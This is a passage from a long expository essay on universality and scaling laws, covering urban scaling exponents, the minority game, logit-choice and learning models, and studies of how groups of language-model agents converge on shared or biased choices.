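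The first prediction agrees with his data on the roads of 415 American urban areas, which give 0.849 ± 0.038. The second does not quite agree with the economic output of 363 American metropolitan areas, which gives 1.126 ± 0.023. A more general version of the theory can fit this result with a parameter that describes the geometry of people's journeys. As the parameter rises from 0 to 1, the output exponent rises from 1 to 7/6, and a value of about 0.67 would match the data. But this parameter is adjustable, whereas the exponents of the three-dimensional Ising model have no adjustable parameters.

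Other assumptions also lead to exponents above 1. *Superlinear Scaling for Innovation in Cities* (2008) derives them from a model of social networks. Ribeiro and Rybski review many competing explanations in *Mathematical models to explain the origin of urban scaling laws*. The predicted exponents often differ by only 0.05 to 0.1, so telling the theories apart requires very accurate estimates from data.

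### Curves, boundaries and fluctuations

*Scaling and Hierarchy in Urban Economies* (Shalizi, 2011) showed that the power law fits American cities well mostly because larger cities produce more by having more people. Population accounts for 96% of the variation in the logarithm of total economic output across 366 metropolitan areas, and it would still account for 94% if output per person were unrelated to city size.

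For output per person, the figure falls to 24%. The power law predicts a randomly chosen city's output per person to within about 26%, compared with about 30% when the same value is predicted for every city. Shalizi found that a curve that levels off in large cities fits as well as the power law, but the two would give very different forecasts for a city larger than any in the data.

Shalizi also offered an economic explanation. Specialised services such as finance and corporate management need many customers, so they concentrate in large cities, and they produce a lot per worker. When he took into account the shares of four such industries in 133 cities, the remaining effect of population on output per person was almost zero. *The hypothesis of urban scaling* (2013) replies that this explanation is redundant because having such industries is part of what it means to be a large city. The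 two sides mostly disagree about how to use the data. If Shalizi is right, output per person should not rise in a city that gains residents without gaining these industries.

The exponent also depends on where one draws a city's boundary. In *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws* (2013), Arcaute, Hatna and colleagues divided England and Wales into cities in more than 20,000 ways, varying the minimum population density and the share of residents who commute to the centre. Total income was almost exactly proportional to population under every definition. Patents grew faster than population among cities with more than 10,000 people, but with a minimum of 50,000 the researchers could not rule out proportionality. Some cities of more than 180,000 people had no patents in over ten years, while Cambridge had far more than its size would suggest.

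The estimated exponent also depends on statistical assumptions. The usual method fits a straight line to the logarithms of the data, and so gives a village as much weight as a city of a million. Leitão, Miotto and colleagues (2016), in *Is this scaling nonlinear?*, compared it with four other models, which make different assumptions about how much cities of the same size vary. For cinema attendance in European cities, the usual method gave an exponent of 1.46 ± 0.19, but a model that let the variation change with city size gave 1.00 ± 0.30. For AIDS deaths in Brazil, the exponent was 0.61 in a model that the small places dominated and 1.04 in one that gave each person equal weight. A model that gives each city equal weight may describe most of Brazil's 5,565 municipalities, but half the population lives in only 201 of them.

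Leitão and colleagues studied 15 data sets and found that the quantity measured grew in proportion to population in four, faster than population in four and more slowly in three. The other four were inconclusive. Twelve of the 15 data sets were incompatible with all five models, so these classifications depend on which model fit least badly. The choice of method still affects results in recent work. *Evolving spatiotemporal patterns and urban scaling of deaths from external causes* (2026) reports that two fitting methods agree about suicides and accidents in Brazilian cities but not about homicides.

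### One city over time

Even a precise exponent for many cities in one year would not show how any of them grows. Suppose that one city has a million people on 100 square kilometres and another has ten million on 500, and that each city's area grows in proportion to its population. Comparing the two gives an exponent of 0.7, because the larger city has ten times the people and five times the area. But if the smaller city grew to ten million, it would cover 1,000 square kilometres, twice the area predicted from the exponent. The exponent reflects a difference in density between the cities that existed before either grew.

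Marquis and Barthelemy (2026), in *Urban scaling and the dynamics of individual cities*, found this pattern in 19 real cities. Each city's built-up area grew roughly in proportion to its population, sometimes with a change in density along the way, while comparisons between the cities gave exponents of 0.5 to 0.7. For wages in 363 American metropolitan areas, the exponent across cities was about 1.13 and stayed stable from 1969 to 2015, while the average exponent within individual cities was between 4 and 5.

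This large number mostly reflects national economic trends. If a city's population grows by 1% a year while wages rise by 5% a year everywhere, fitting a power law to the city's history gives an exponent of about 5, even if population growth has no effect on wages. Kirkley (2026), in *Detectability limits of scaling laws*, removed national trends from the personal incomes of 381 American metropolitan areas from 1969 to 2019. The exponent was 1.071 ± 0.018 across cities and 1.013 ± 0.040 within individual cities. The first exponent implies that doubling a city's population would raise income per person by 5%. The second implies a rise of 1%, with a range from a 2% fall to a 4% rise.

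Kirkley also calculated how much data it would take to settle such questions. If each city can have its own constant *c*, data from a single year cannot distinguish between any two exponents, because a suitable choice of constants makes both fit equally well. The exponent has to be estimated from changes within cities over time, but a city's deviation from the law can last for decades, so each further year adds little information. Distinguishing between exponents that differ by 0.05 takes about two decades of data on all 381 cities with the best possible method, and nearly four with the standard one. With data on only one city, it would take centuries to millennia.

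The distinction matters for policy. *Large cities lose their growth advantage as countries urbanize* (2025) calculates how a country's total output depends on the urban exponent and the distribution of city sizes. With an exponent of 1.15, one city of ten million would produce 41% more than ten cities of one million. With Kirkley's exponent for growth within cities, the difference would be 3%.

### Firms and the insides of cities

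Companies show a similar regularity in how much their growth varies. In 1996 Michael Stanley and colleagues reported that among American manufacturing companies, the spread of yearly growth rates falls roughly as the company's size raised to the power −1/6, so a company 100 times larger has a bit less than half the spread. If a company consisted of equal units that grew independently, the power would be −1/2, and the larger company would have a tenth of the spread. In 1998 Youngki Lee and colleagues found nearly the same power as Stanley's for the economies of whole countries.

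An investor could use this exponent and a company's size to estimate how uncertain the company's growth is. But many kinds of organisation could produce the same exponent, since any value between 0 and −1/2 can arise if a company's units differ greatly in size or tend to grow together.

Recent studies also examine scaling inside cities. *Nested economies of scale in global city mass* (2025) finds economies of scale in the mass of built structures, both between cities and between neighbourhoods of the same city. *Hyperscaling of spatial fluctuations constrains the development of urban populations* (2026) uses detailed population maps of 477 urban areas over five decades to estimate two exponents. One describes the fractal geometry of a city's populated space, and the other describes how variations in population change with the scale of observation. Both differ between cities, but they are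 systematically linked. Ising and Heisenberg magnets also obey the same relation between their exponents, although they belong to different universality classes. The link could therefore help planners work out one exponent from the other, but it does not put all cities in one universality class.

### What each exponent lets one predict

Markets provide many more repeated observations than cities. A stock in the Tokyo study had at least 100,000 large orders, so Sato and Kanazawa could compare small and large ones in the same stock. A city has one history, in which its population changes slowly while its industries, technology and prices also change. The square-root law therefore holds for a single stock over time, as far as anyone can measure, but the urban law does not hold for a single city.

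A fund manager can use the square-root law to predict that selling four times as many shares of any stock will move its price twice as far. Estimating the cost in money also requires the stock's volatility, trading volume and *c*. The tail exponent is less reliable for planning because its value is less certain. If a share price moved by more than 5% on eight days in the past decade, an exponent of 3 implies one day with a move of more than 10% in the next decade, but an exponent of 2 implies two such days and an exponent of 5 implies one in about 40 years. None of these figures gives the date or direction of a move.

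The urban exponent is useful mainly for comparing cities in the same country and year. An economist can use it to estimate a city's wages from its population, or to judge whether a city does well for its size. Like the share of random Game of Life grids that produce a glider, the exponent describes many cases but does not forecast any single one. A mayor who expects another million residents would learn more from how similar cities changed as they grew.

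## Does universality survive when agents learn and act strategically?

Unlike atoms, traders, voters and firms choosing a technical standard try to guess what others will do next. Economists have nevertheless derived the mean-field equation for magnets from a standard theory of individual choice, so some collective laws can survive strategic behaviour. But people also learn, change whom they deal with and react to the state of the whole population, and some of these behaviours change the laws.

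### Players who gain by matching others

Suppose each member of a large population chooses +1 or −1 and then meets another member at random. A player gains *J* if the two choices match and loses *J* if they differ. If the average choice is *m*, a player gains *Jm* on average by choosing +1 and −*Jm* by choosing −1, so the majority's choice is better by 2*J*|*m*|.

Now suppose that players misjudge each payoff by a random amount. Economists usually choose a distribution of errors for which the difference between two errors is below *z* with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*z*/*T*)), where *T* sets the typical size of the errors. A player picks +1 whenever this difference is below 2*Jm*, so

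chance of choosing +1 = 1/(1 + e^(−2*Jm*/*T*)) = ½[1 + tanh(*Jm*/*T*)].

This is the logit choice rule. The average choice is the chance of +1 minus the chance of −1, which is tanh(*Jm*/*T*). If players anticipate the average correctly, *m* = tanh(*Jm*/*T*), which is the mean-field equation with *K* = *J*/*T*. Utility corresponds to energy with its sign reversed, errors correspond to heat, and a private preference for one option acts like a magnetic field. If matching is worth £3 and *T* is £2, *K* is 1.5, which gives the same 93% majority as in a magnet.

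In *The Statistical Mechanics of Strategic Interaction* (1993), Blume studied players on a grid who revise their choices in this way in response to their neighbours. William Brock and Steven Durlauf (2001) developed the version in which everyone responds to the population average. In *Equilibrium Concepts for Social Interaction Models*, Blume and Durlauf point out that the random part of a choice can represent personal reasons the researcher cannot observe, as well as mistakes.

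The exact distribution of the errors matters little. If the difference between two errors has density *g*(0) at zero, a majority appears when *J* exceeds 1/(4*g*(0)). This threshold is 0.55 times the standard deviation of that difference for the logit rule and 0.63 times for a normal distribution, but the order-parameter exponent is one half in both cases. A completely flat distribution produces a jump instead, as it does for the natural frequencies of oscillators.

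The match with magnets does not hold for every game. According to a thesis by Kiraly, games played repeatedly under the logit rule are equivalent to magnetic models if they are potential games. In a potential game, a single function of everyone's choices changes by exactly the amount a player gains by switching, so it can serve as the energy. Matching games have such a function, but rock–paper–scissors does not, because players can keep gaining by switching in turn and still end up back at their original choices.

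The outcome can depend as much on what players know as on what they want. If players on a line each care only about their two neighbours and respond to those neighbours' actual choices, they form an Ising chain, which never orders. Blume and Durlauf also consider players who respond to the choices they expect from their neighbours. Because expectations do not fluctuate, a majority can last on a line as soon as *J* exceeds *T*, so dimension, which determines whether a magnet can order, is irrelevant for these players. Opposite conventions can also coexist. With five players, *J* = 1 and *T* = 0.35, there is an equilibrium in which the two end players have averages of −0.99 and +0.99.

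### A game in which the majority loses

In many situations people gain by being different. The economist Brian Arthur's 1994 example was a bar that is enjoyable only when it is not crowded. Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang turned it into the minority game in 1997:

1. An odd number of players, *N*, each choose side 0 or side 1. Those on the less popular side win.
2. Everyone sees which side won in each of the last *M* rounds. With a memory of *M* = 3, there are eight possible histories.
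3. A strategy is a table that lists a choice for every possible history. Each player receives a few random tables at the start, usually two, and keeps them.
4. After each round, players give a point to each of their tables that would have picked the winning side, whether or not they used it.
5. In the next round, they use the table with the most points and toss a coin if there is a tie.

No table can be best for everyone, since a side that everyone chose would lose. Each side attracts half the players on average, so the interesting quantity is σ, the standard deviation of the number on one side. When σ is small, the losing side is only slightly larger than the winning one, so more players win. If 101 players chose at random, σ would be about 5.

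Savit, Manuca and Riolo, in *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses*, simulated games with 11 to 1,001 players. When they plotted σ²/*N* against

α = 2^*M*/*N*,

the number of possible histories per player, the results for different memories and populations fell on nearly the same curve. The number of players and the length of their memory therefore seemed to matter only through this ratio.

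If α is small, players crowd onto the same side. Suppose side 1 wins the first time a particular history occurs. Every table that recommends side 1 for that history gains a point. When the history next occurs, only players whose two tables both recommend side 0 choose side 0, about a quarter of the population. With 101 players, about 76 choose side 1 and lose. The tables that recommend side 0 then gain a point, the scores are level again, and the cycle restarts. The swings are proportional to *N*, much larger than under random choice. If α is very large, few players have similar tables and the outcome resembles random choice. At intermediate α, players do better than random choice although they never communicate.

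With 101 players, fluctuations were smallest at a memory of 6 (α = 0.63). At a memory of 5 (α = 0.32), they were still smaller than under random choice, but the last five winning sides no longer contained information about the next one. Savit and colleagues call this an efficient market, because competition has removed every pattern that the players' tables could exploit. At a memory of 6 or more, some players won more than half the time.

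### Why the transition is near 0.34

In *Statistical mechanics of systems with heterogeneous agents*, Challet, Marsili and Zecchina solved a version of the game for infinitely many players. With two tables each, the transition is at α = 0.3374. To remove every pattern, the players must balance the two sides for each possible history, which gives 2^*M* conditions. Players can help meet these conditions by mixing their two tables, but some find that one table is always better and stop switching. At the transition, the number of players who still switch equals the number of histories, about 34 for every 100 players. With more histories than this, too few players switch to meet every condition, and some patterns remain.

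The location of the transition depends on how many tables each player has. Marsili, Challet and Zecchina's *Exact solution of a modified El Farol's bar problem* gives it as about *S*/2 − 0.66 for *S* tables, or 0.84 for three. A population of 101 players with a memory of 6 is on one side of the transition with two tables each and on the other side with three. Each player has a reason to want more tables, but the players can end up worse off if everyone gets them.

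### When memory is a detail

The solution relies on a surprising simplification from Cavagna's *Irrelevance of memory in the minority game*, which replaced the true history in each round with a random string shown to all the players. With 101 players, the fluctuations were the same as with the true history at every memory length. When each player saw a different string, the result was the same as random choice. The players thus coordinate through a shared signal, even a meaningless one, and the feedback from past results to future choices looked like an irrelevant detail.

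Later work limited this result on both sides of the transition. Challet and Marsili, in *Relevance of memory in Minority Games*, found that true histories give smaller fluctuations than random ones above the transition. Some true histories occur more often than others there, which reduces the effective number of histories and so lowers α. Coolen, in *Generating functional analysis of Minority Games with real market histories*, agrees that the frequencies differ but holds that true and random histories give the same fluctuations in the standard game.

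Below the transition, the difference between true and random histories appears only in large populations. Ho, Man and colleagues simulated up to 3,232 players in *Memory Is Relevant In The Symmetric Phase Of The Minority Game*. When α was below about 0.2, true histories gave larger fluctuations than random ones, and the gap grew with the number of players. Each true history tends to occur twice in every 2^(*M*+1) rounds, with a different winner each time, so the scores all become equal at the same time and the crowds form again. The single curve that Savit and colleagues found therefore fails at small α, much as the smooth transition in early simulations of flocks disappeared in larger ones.

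### A small correction with a large effect

Players in the minority game ignore their own effect on the result. When a player follows a table and joins side 1, they make that side slightly more crowded, which lowers the table's score. The unused table's score doesn't include this penalty, so the table looks better than it is, and the player keeps switching. Marsili and colleagues let players correct for this by adding a small bonus to the score of the table in use. They also made learning smoother by having players choose between tables by the logit rule, with past scores in place of payoffs.

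Above the transition, the bonus reduces the fluctuations gradually. Below it, any bonus above zero reduces them abruptly, even though one player's effect is tiny compared with the fluctuations of a large population. When crowds form, the drop can be of several orders of magnitude. Below the transition, there are more switching players than conditions to satisfy, so many combinations of tables balance the two sides equally well. Players therefore have no lasting reason to stay with one table, and a small advantage that recurs every round is enough to make them settle on one.

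The same features of learning can therefore be irrelevant on one side of the transition and important on the other.

| Feature of the players | α above 0.34 | α below 0.34 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial beliefs about their tables | Forgotten in the long run | Lasting effect |
| Speed of learning | No effect on the final state | Faster learning gives larger fluctuations |
| True instead of random histories | Smaller fluctuations, though Coolen disagrees | Larger fluctuations if α is below about 0.2 |
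| Bonus for the table in use | Gradual reduction in fluctuations | Sudden reduction, however small the bonus |

### Learning that moves the parameters

The economist Robert Lucas raised a more general objection in 1976. Forecasters estimate a relationship from past data and use it to predict the effect of a new policy. But the relationship depends on people's decisions, which change with the policy. The classic example is the Phillips curve, which showed lower unemployment in years of higher inflation. If a government raises inflation to reduce unemployment, workers and firms come to expect higher prices and build them into wages, so the relationship changes.

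The logit equation is vulnerable to this critique because *K* is the value of matching divided by the size of players' errors, and people and governments can change both. Suppose matching is worth 1 and the errors have size 1.25, so that *K* is 0.8. A researcher who measures *K* would correctly predict that no majority will form. If practice then reduces the errors to 0.8, *K* rises to 1.25 and about 86% of players make the same choice, although nobody's preferences have changed. The law keeps the same form and exponents, but the prediction that no majority will form is now wrong.

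Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, is a concrete example of this because its designer sets the amount of noise. In Q-learning, an agent estimates the value of each action and moves the estimate towards the latest reward. If the agent chooses by the logit rule, *T* is its exploration rate, which sets how often it tries actions that look worse. In a large population of such agents playing the matching game, the estimates settle when they equal the average rewards, *Jm* and −*Jm*, which again gives *m* = tanh(*Jm*/*T*).

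In 2021, Stefanos Leonardos and Georgios Piliouras proved that agents using a smooth version of Q-learning converge to equilibria of the logit rule in a broad class of potential games. They also showed that a tiny change in exploration can abruptly alter how many equilibria exist and which are stable, which can raise or lower the agents' rewards.

For example, suppose *J* is 1, option +1 has an extra payoff of 0.1 and option −1 has a penalty of 0.1. At an exploration rate of 0.4, a population that starts with the worse option stays with it, with about 99% choosing −1. If the designer slowly raises the rate, this equilibrium disappears in a fold at about 0.73 and the population moves to +1. When the rate returns to 0.4, more than 99% choose +1. The final state depends on past and present exploration rates, so a forecaster needs to know both.

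### Players who watch the majority

An atom in a magnet responds to its surroundings in the same way whatever the state of the whole magnet, but people can change their behaviour in response to an opinion poll or a market share. This can remove a phase transition or make it discontinuous.

Suppose first that a share *q* of the players prefer to go against the majority, with the same strength as the others follow it. The equation becomes

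*m* = (1 − 2*q*) tanh(*Km*).

If a quarter of the players oppose the majority, the threshold for a stable majority rises from *K* = 1 to *K* = 2. If half or more do, no value of *K* produces a stable majority. Blume and Durlauf found a similar result when everyone also slightly prefers one option. If few players oppose the majority, the population can settle on the option everyone likes less, but if half do, only one equilibrium remains.

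Now suppose instead that everyone follows the majority, and that matching becomes more valuable as the majority grows, as it might for a firm choosing a technical standard. If the gain from matching is *J*(1 + *m*²), it doubles between an even split and full agreement, and

*m* = tanh(*K*(*m* + *m*³)).

An even split is still stable until *K* reaches 1, where the average jumps from 0 to 0.95 and about 97% of players make the same choice. If *K* then falls, the majority lasts until *K* is about 0.83. The transition is a jump instead of gradual whenever the gain from matching is more than a third larger at full agreement than at an even split. An experimenter who measures *K* only in evenly split populations cannot tell which kind of transition will occur, because *m*³ is negligible there. They would also have to show players a large majority and measure how strongly they respond, which is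 possible with language-model agents too.

### Players who choose their contacts

People also stop dealing with those they disagree with. In *Nonequilibrium phase transition in the coevolution of networks and opinions*, Holme and Newman added this habit to the voter model, in which people copy their contacts' opinions. Each person starts with one of many opinions and some random contacts. At each step, a randomly chosen person either replaces a contact with someone who shares their opinion, which happens with a fixed probability, or adopts a contact's opinion. The process ends when nobody has a contact who disagrees with them.

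If nobody changes contacts and people have four on average, about 98% of the population is connected and eventually agrees. If people only change contacts, no opinions change, and the population splits into groups as small as those that shared an opinion at the start. Holme and Newman found a continuous transition from one large community to many small ones as the probability of changing contacts rises. *A multi-opinion evolving voter model with infinitely many phase transitions* (2013) reports that in their simulations, with four contacts per person and ten people per opinion at the start, the transition occurred at a probability of about 0.46.

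The probability of changing contacts is therefore a new control parameter, and measuring how people copy each other would not reveal it. *Critical phenomena in complex networks* (2007) adds that this transition depends on the population's initial state, unlike the usual one in which a random network becomes connected. The way people choose new contacts also matters, since the 2013 paper finds infinitely many transitions in a variant where the new contact need not share the person's opinion.

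### Which kinds of adaptation matter

If everyone in a population responds smoothly to the average choice and treats both options alike, the average response to a small majority *m* must have the form *Km* − *cm*³. When *c* is positive, a majority appears gradually as *K* passes 1, and the order-parameter exponent is one half. Learning to make fewer errors, higher stakes and a minority of contrarians all change *K* and *c* but leave *c* positive, so they shift the threshold but not the exponent. A preference for joining large majorities can make *c* negative, which turns the gradual transition into a jump.

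The test fails when the average choice is not enough to describe the population. When contacts change, the network is part of the population's state. In the minority game, the description must also include how players respond to each history, and even a tiny correction to their learning can alter the outcome. These adaptations add relevant parameters, which researchers have so far found by solving or simulating each model. Finding them in a real population would require an experiment that lets people keep learning and change contacts, since one that fixes both would miss these effects.

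## Can groups of language-model agents be described by a few parameters?

A language-model agent is a program that chooses its actions or stated opinions by querying a large language model. Such agents are easier to measure than voters or traders, because an experimenter can show an agent any majority, ask for its choice hundreds of times and record how the answers change. Several research teams have found this way that short formulas fit many of the responses. To be useful for forecasting, a formula must also predict the behaviour of groups that were not used to fit it.

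### One curve for most models

In *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025) gave groups of agents a choice between two arbitrary labels, such as "Opinion A" and "Opinion B". Every agent starts with a random label. At each step, the program picks one agent, shows it the current labels of all the others and asks it to choose again. *Science Advances* published the study in 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*.

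In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo agents became unanimous in all 20 runs after about ten updates each, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo agents never did. To explain the difference, the researchers measured how often an agent chooses the first label when the average choice of the group is *m*. For nine of the ten models they tested, this probability is approximately

½[tanh(β*m*) + 1].

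The majority force β measures how strongly an agent follows the majority it sees. The formula is the logit choice rule for players who gain by matching others. A large group of such agents obeys the mean-field equation with *K* = β. If β is 1, a 60–40 majority attracts 60% of the agents who see it, so it barely changes. If β is 3, the same majority attracts 77% and grows.

De Marzo told ScienceAlert that every model "obeys the same mathematical law, with only one number changing between them". The 2025 version of the paper has one exception, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which leaned slightly against the majority when the group was almost evenly split.

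The fitted curve describes one agent's choice, so its predictions for whole groups need a separate test. In a mean-field magnet with β = 3.75, the time the spins take to align is proportional to the logarithm of their number, so larger magnets take only slightly longer. Groups of up to 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents followed this prediction, although there was only one run at the largest size.

In most models, the majority force β fell as the group grew. Above a critical size (about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B and about 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo), a group was very unlikely to become unanimous.

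### How a group gets stuck against its own bias

Arbitrary labels leave out the preferences that models have on most real questions. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeated the experiment with nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions, from "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels" to "cats" and "dogs". The groups had 50 agents, who kept no memory of earlier steps. The probability of choosing the first opinion now needed a second parameter:

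½{tanh[β(*m* + *h*)] + 1}.

The intrinsic bias *h* is the agent's preference for one option, independent of what the others choose. It is measured on the same scale as the majority *m*. An agent with *h* = 0.2 is undecided when a 60–40 majority opposes its favourite, because *m* is then −0.2 and the two cancel.

When the researchers plotted the probability against β(*m* + *h*), almost all models and opinion pairs fell on one curve. Because β and *h* were adjusted for each pair, this mainly shows that the responses are S-shaped, and other S-shaped formulas might fit nearly as well. The more demanding test is whether β and *h* predict when a group can get stuck on the option its members like less.

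Suppose that *h* is positive, so the agents prefer +1. The group can get stuck on −1 if

*m* = tanh[β(*m* + *h*)]

has a stable solution with negative *m*. When the bias is weak and β is above 1, there is such a solution, and it vanishes in a fold when the bias becomes too strong. At that point, the curve on the right-hand side only touches the straight line *m*, so the two have the same slope as well as the same value.

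The slope of the line is 1. The slope of tanh(*x*) is 1 − tanh²(*x*), and at a solution the tanh equals *m*, so the slope of the curve is β(1 − *m*²). Setting this equal to 1 gives

*m* = −√(1 − 1/β).

To find the bias at which this happens, undo the tanh in the original equation. With artanh as the inverse of tanh, β(*m* + *h*) = artanh(*m*), and therefore

|*h*| = √(1 − 1/β) − artanh(√(1 − 1/β))/β.

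For β = 2, the square root is 0.707 and its artanh is 0.881, so the boundary lies at |*h*| = 0.707 − 0.881/2 = 0.27. A group can stay stuck only if its bias is weaker than this.

| Majority force β | Largest bias that allows a group to get stuck | Share holding the disliked option at that bias | How often an agent picks its favourite when it sees an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.05 | 70% | 53% |
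| 1.5 | 0.14 | 79% | 60% |
| 2 | 0.27 | 85% | 74% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 91% | 93% |
| 5 | 0.61 | 95% | 99.8% |

If β is 1 or less, no group can get stuck. If β is 5, a group can hold on to an option that its members would choose only about once in 400 times if the group were evenly split, so testing agents one at a time would give little warning of this.

The outcome changes abruptly at the boundary. For example, if β = 2 and 95% of a group hold the disliked option, *m* starts at −0.9. With *h* = 0.2, repeatedly applying the equation brings *m* to about −0.87, where it stays. With *h* = 0.3, *m* rises slowly to −0.83, −0.79 and −0.75. It turns positive after 11 rounds, and the group soon settles on its preferred option. A finite group can also switch by chance, so a "stuck" group stays stuck for a long time rather than permanently.

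To test the boundary, De Marzo and colleagues chose 20 opinion pairs at random for each model and ran ten groups for each pair, with 95% of the agents starting on the disliked option. Groups below the boundary mostly stayed on that option, and groups above it returned to their favourite. This counts as a prediction because β and *h* describe the choices of single agents, while the test measured what whole groups did over time.

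More than 60% of opinion pairs fell inside this region for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. Gemma groups that started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" always settled on self-identification. When 70% of agents started with biological sex classification, some groups settled on each option, and when 90% did, nearly all groups stayed with it. Gemma groups always returned to "renewable energy" from "fossil fuels", and Llama 3.1 8B groups did not get stuck on the gender question. Groups also show hysteresis. A committed minority can tip a group to the other option, and the group can stay there after the minority has left.

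In this work, a group counts as misaligned if it settles on the opposite of what it would choose from an even start. This definition doesn't depend on which choice people would approve of, so if the group's bias is undesirable, the "misaligned" outcome could be the better one.

### What changes the fitted numbers

De Marzo and colleagues also tested five wordings of the prompt. The S-shaped curve remained, but β and *h* changed enough to move some opinion pairs across the boundary. A forecaster would therefore have to measure β and *h* with the prompt that the agents will receive.

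The effect of group size is less clear. In the 2026 study, for three models and three opinion pairs, β stayed stable or rose slightly as the group grew from 20 to 500 agents, while the bias weakened. In the earlier study, β fell with size for most models. The studies used different models, and one used arbitrary labels while the other used meaningful opinions, so either difference might explain the disagreement. This affects forecasts, because if β falls with size, a large group may never agree, but if β holds steady while the bias weakens, a large group is more likely than a small one to get stuck.

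Sampling temperature is another candidate for a control parameter. It is a setting that makes a language model choose less probable words more often, and its name comes from the same mathematics as the temperature of a magnet. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, treated it as the noise in a mean-field equation. If each agent sees the answers of *z* others, the equation for the average answer in the next round is

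*m* (next round) = tanh[(λ*zm* + *h*)/*T*],

where λ is the strength of conformity and *T* is the sampling temperature. A shared answer should emerge when λ*z*/*T* exceeds about 1, even if each agent has only a slight bias. In groups of about ten, this appears as a crossover.

Okawa tested 11 models on choices between two neutral symbols, and on a task in which agents assign jobs to a man or a woman. Groups quickly settled on a biased answer at low temperatures but not at high ones. The same happened in more practical tasks. Ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents that recommended investments converged on American stocks when the temperature was below about 0.5, and their returns were lower. Six GPT-3.5 agents that compared answers from two models converged on favouring GPT-3.5's answers.

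However, De Marzo and colleagues found that β barely changed in Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B when the temperature rose from 0.1 to 0.5. It would have become five times smaller if temperature simply divided the majority force. Their program shuffled the list of agents and renamed them before every query. Much of the noise may therefore have come from the changing lists, which can alter a model's answer even when it always picks the most probable word.

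Okawa's equation also makes the group's pull on each agent proportional to the number of agents it sees. In the experiments with 20 to 1,000 agents, the response depended mostly on the majority's share of the group, and β stayed roughly steady or fell as groups grew. A value of λ from a three-agent debate therefore cannot simply be applied to a group of 100.

### Mixing different models

Most of these experiments used copies of a single model, but a mixed group is a strong test because a researcher can fit each model separately and then predict how the mixture behaves. Okawa did this with GPT-4.1, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek V3 at a temperature of 1.2. The equation for a mixed group averages its members' tanh curves, each with its own conformity and bias. Okawa estimated these parameters from groups of three identical agents, then predicted the behaviour of groups with one agent from each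 model.

The predictions agreed closely with the experiments. As Okawa varied the bias that the program added to one option, the final average ranged from −0.7 to 0.5 in uniform groups, but only from −0.5 to 0.2 in mixed groups. Mixed groups respond more gradually because an average of several different S-shaped curves rises less steeply than the steepest of them, an effect physicists call the rounding of a transition. Giving copies of the same model different sampling temperatures also reduced bias and improved performance in both the investment and the judging tasks.

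Diversity does not always make a transition gentler. If two equal halves of a population have strong opposite preferences, a majority can appear with a jump. Okawa did not test such a mixture. A mixture of models may also be less diverse than it looks. De Marzo and colleagues found that most pairs of models lean the same way on most of the 100 opinion pairs, so a mixture may still share a bias.

### Agents that remember

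In the experiments described so far, each agent saw the whole group. In the naming game, agents meet in pairs and each knows only its own recent meetings. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, ran the game with 24 agents, ten letters as possible names and four models. In each meeting, both agents choose a letter. They gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they differ. The prompt lists an agent's last five meetings and does not mention the larger population.

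Every population agreed on one letter, usually by about the fifteenth round. The minimal naming game, which contains no language model, reproduced how quickly the share of successful meetings rose. But it predicts that all ten letters are equally likely to win, and in the experiments some won much more often than others.

Individual bias does not fully explain this. In a version with two names, Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents chose M 50.8% of the time in their first meeting and 48.7% in their second, both statistically the same as a coin toss, but 56.3% in their third. An agent that had played M and met Q, and then played Q and met M, chose M 85% of the time. An agent with the same history but the letters swapped chose Q only 45% of the time. The agents' bias appeared only in response to certain histories, so a single number *h*, measured before the game starts, would have missed it.

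Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, dealt with this by recording the probability that the language model assigns to each name after every possible history. With two names and a memory of five meetings, there are 1,365 histories, including the shorter ones at the start of the game. They then simulated populations from these probabilities, which takes far less computation than querying the model, and checked that the simulations closely matched games played by the models themselves.

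One study tested four models on 11 pairs of words. In groups of 24, interaction sometimes strengthened the agents' individual preference, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes created a preference where there had been none. For example, Llama 3.1 agents individually preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more favoured "gay". The four models had almost identical individual preferences between "her" and "his", yet populations of Qwen and Phi agents converged on "her", while populations of GPT-4o and Llama agents converged on "his".

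Chance matters less in a larger population. GPT-4o populations choosing between "White" and "African" agreed on "African" in 60% of runs with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with 100 and 100% with 1,000. Flint and colleagues explain this with a mean-field theory that tracks the share of agents with each history. An agent's history changes when it meets a partner, and the stored probabilities determine how often each change happens. The theory contains no chance events, so it predicts one outcome for each starting state.

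For most models and word pairs, the theory has two possible end states, one for each word. Sometimes only one of them is stable. When both are, a population that starts with empty memories still moves towards the same one every time. Small populations can reach the other by chance. The size above which simulations always gave the predicted outcome ranged from two agents for Llama with "short" and "tall" to about 10,000 for Qwen with "Black" and "White".

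The theory also explained why large Llama populations, unusually, never agreed on "less" or "more". The calculation shows that both states of agreement are unstable, so the population keeps using both words.

This prediction is successful, but it needs more than a few parameters, because it uses a separate probability for each history, for each model and each pair of words. Flint and colleagues replaced thousands of interacting agents with a complete description of one, which saves a great deal of computation as long as all the agents are alike and can meet anyone. Longer memories would quickly make the method impractical, because each additional meeting roughly quadruples the number of histories.

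### Agents with personas on a network

Agents in real groups often have different roles and do not all communicate with one another. El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) simulated about 10,000 communities with these features in *Physics of Agents*. Most had 32 agents, each with its own persona, on a fixed network whose connections were friendly or unfriendly. The agents either chose between two answers to a mathematics problem or accepted or rejected a political statement. Over eight rounds, they sent their neighbours short messages giving their answer and a reason, and then answered again.

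The fitted rule gives the probability of the answer +1 as 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), where

*x* = (*a* + *b*) × *F* + (*a* − *c*) × *U* + *g*.

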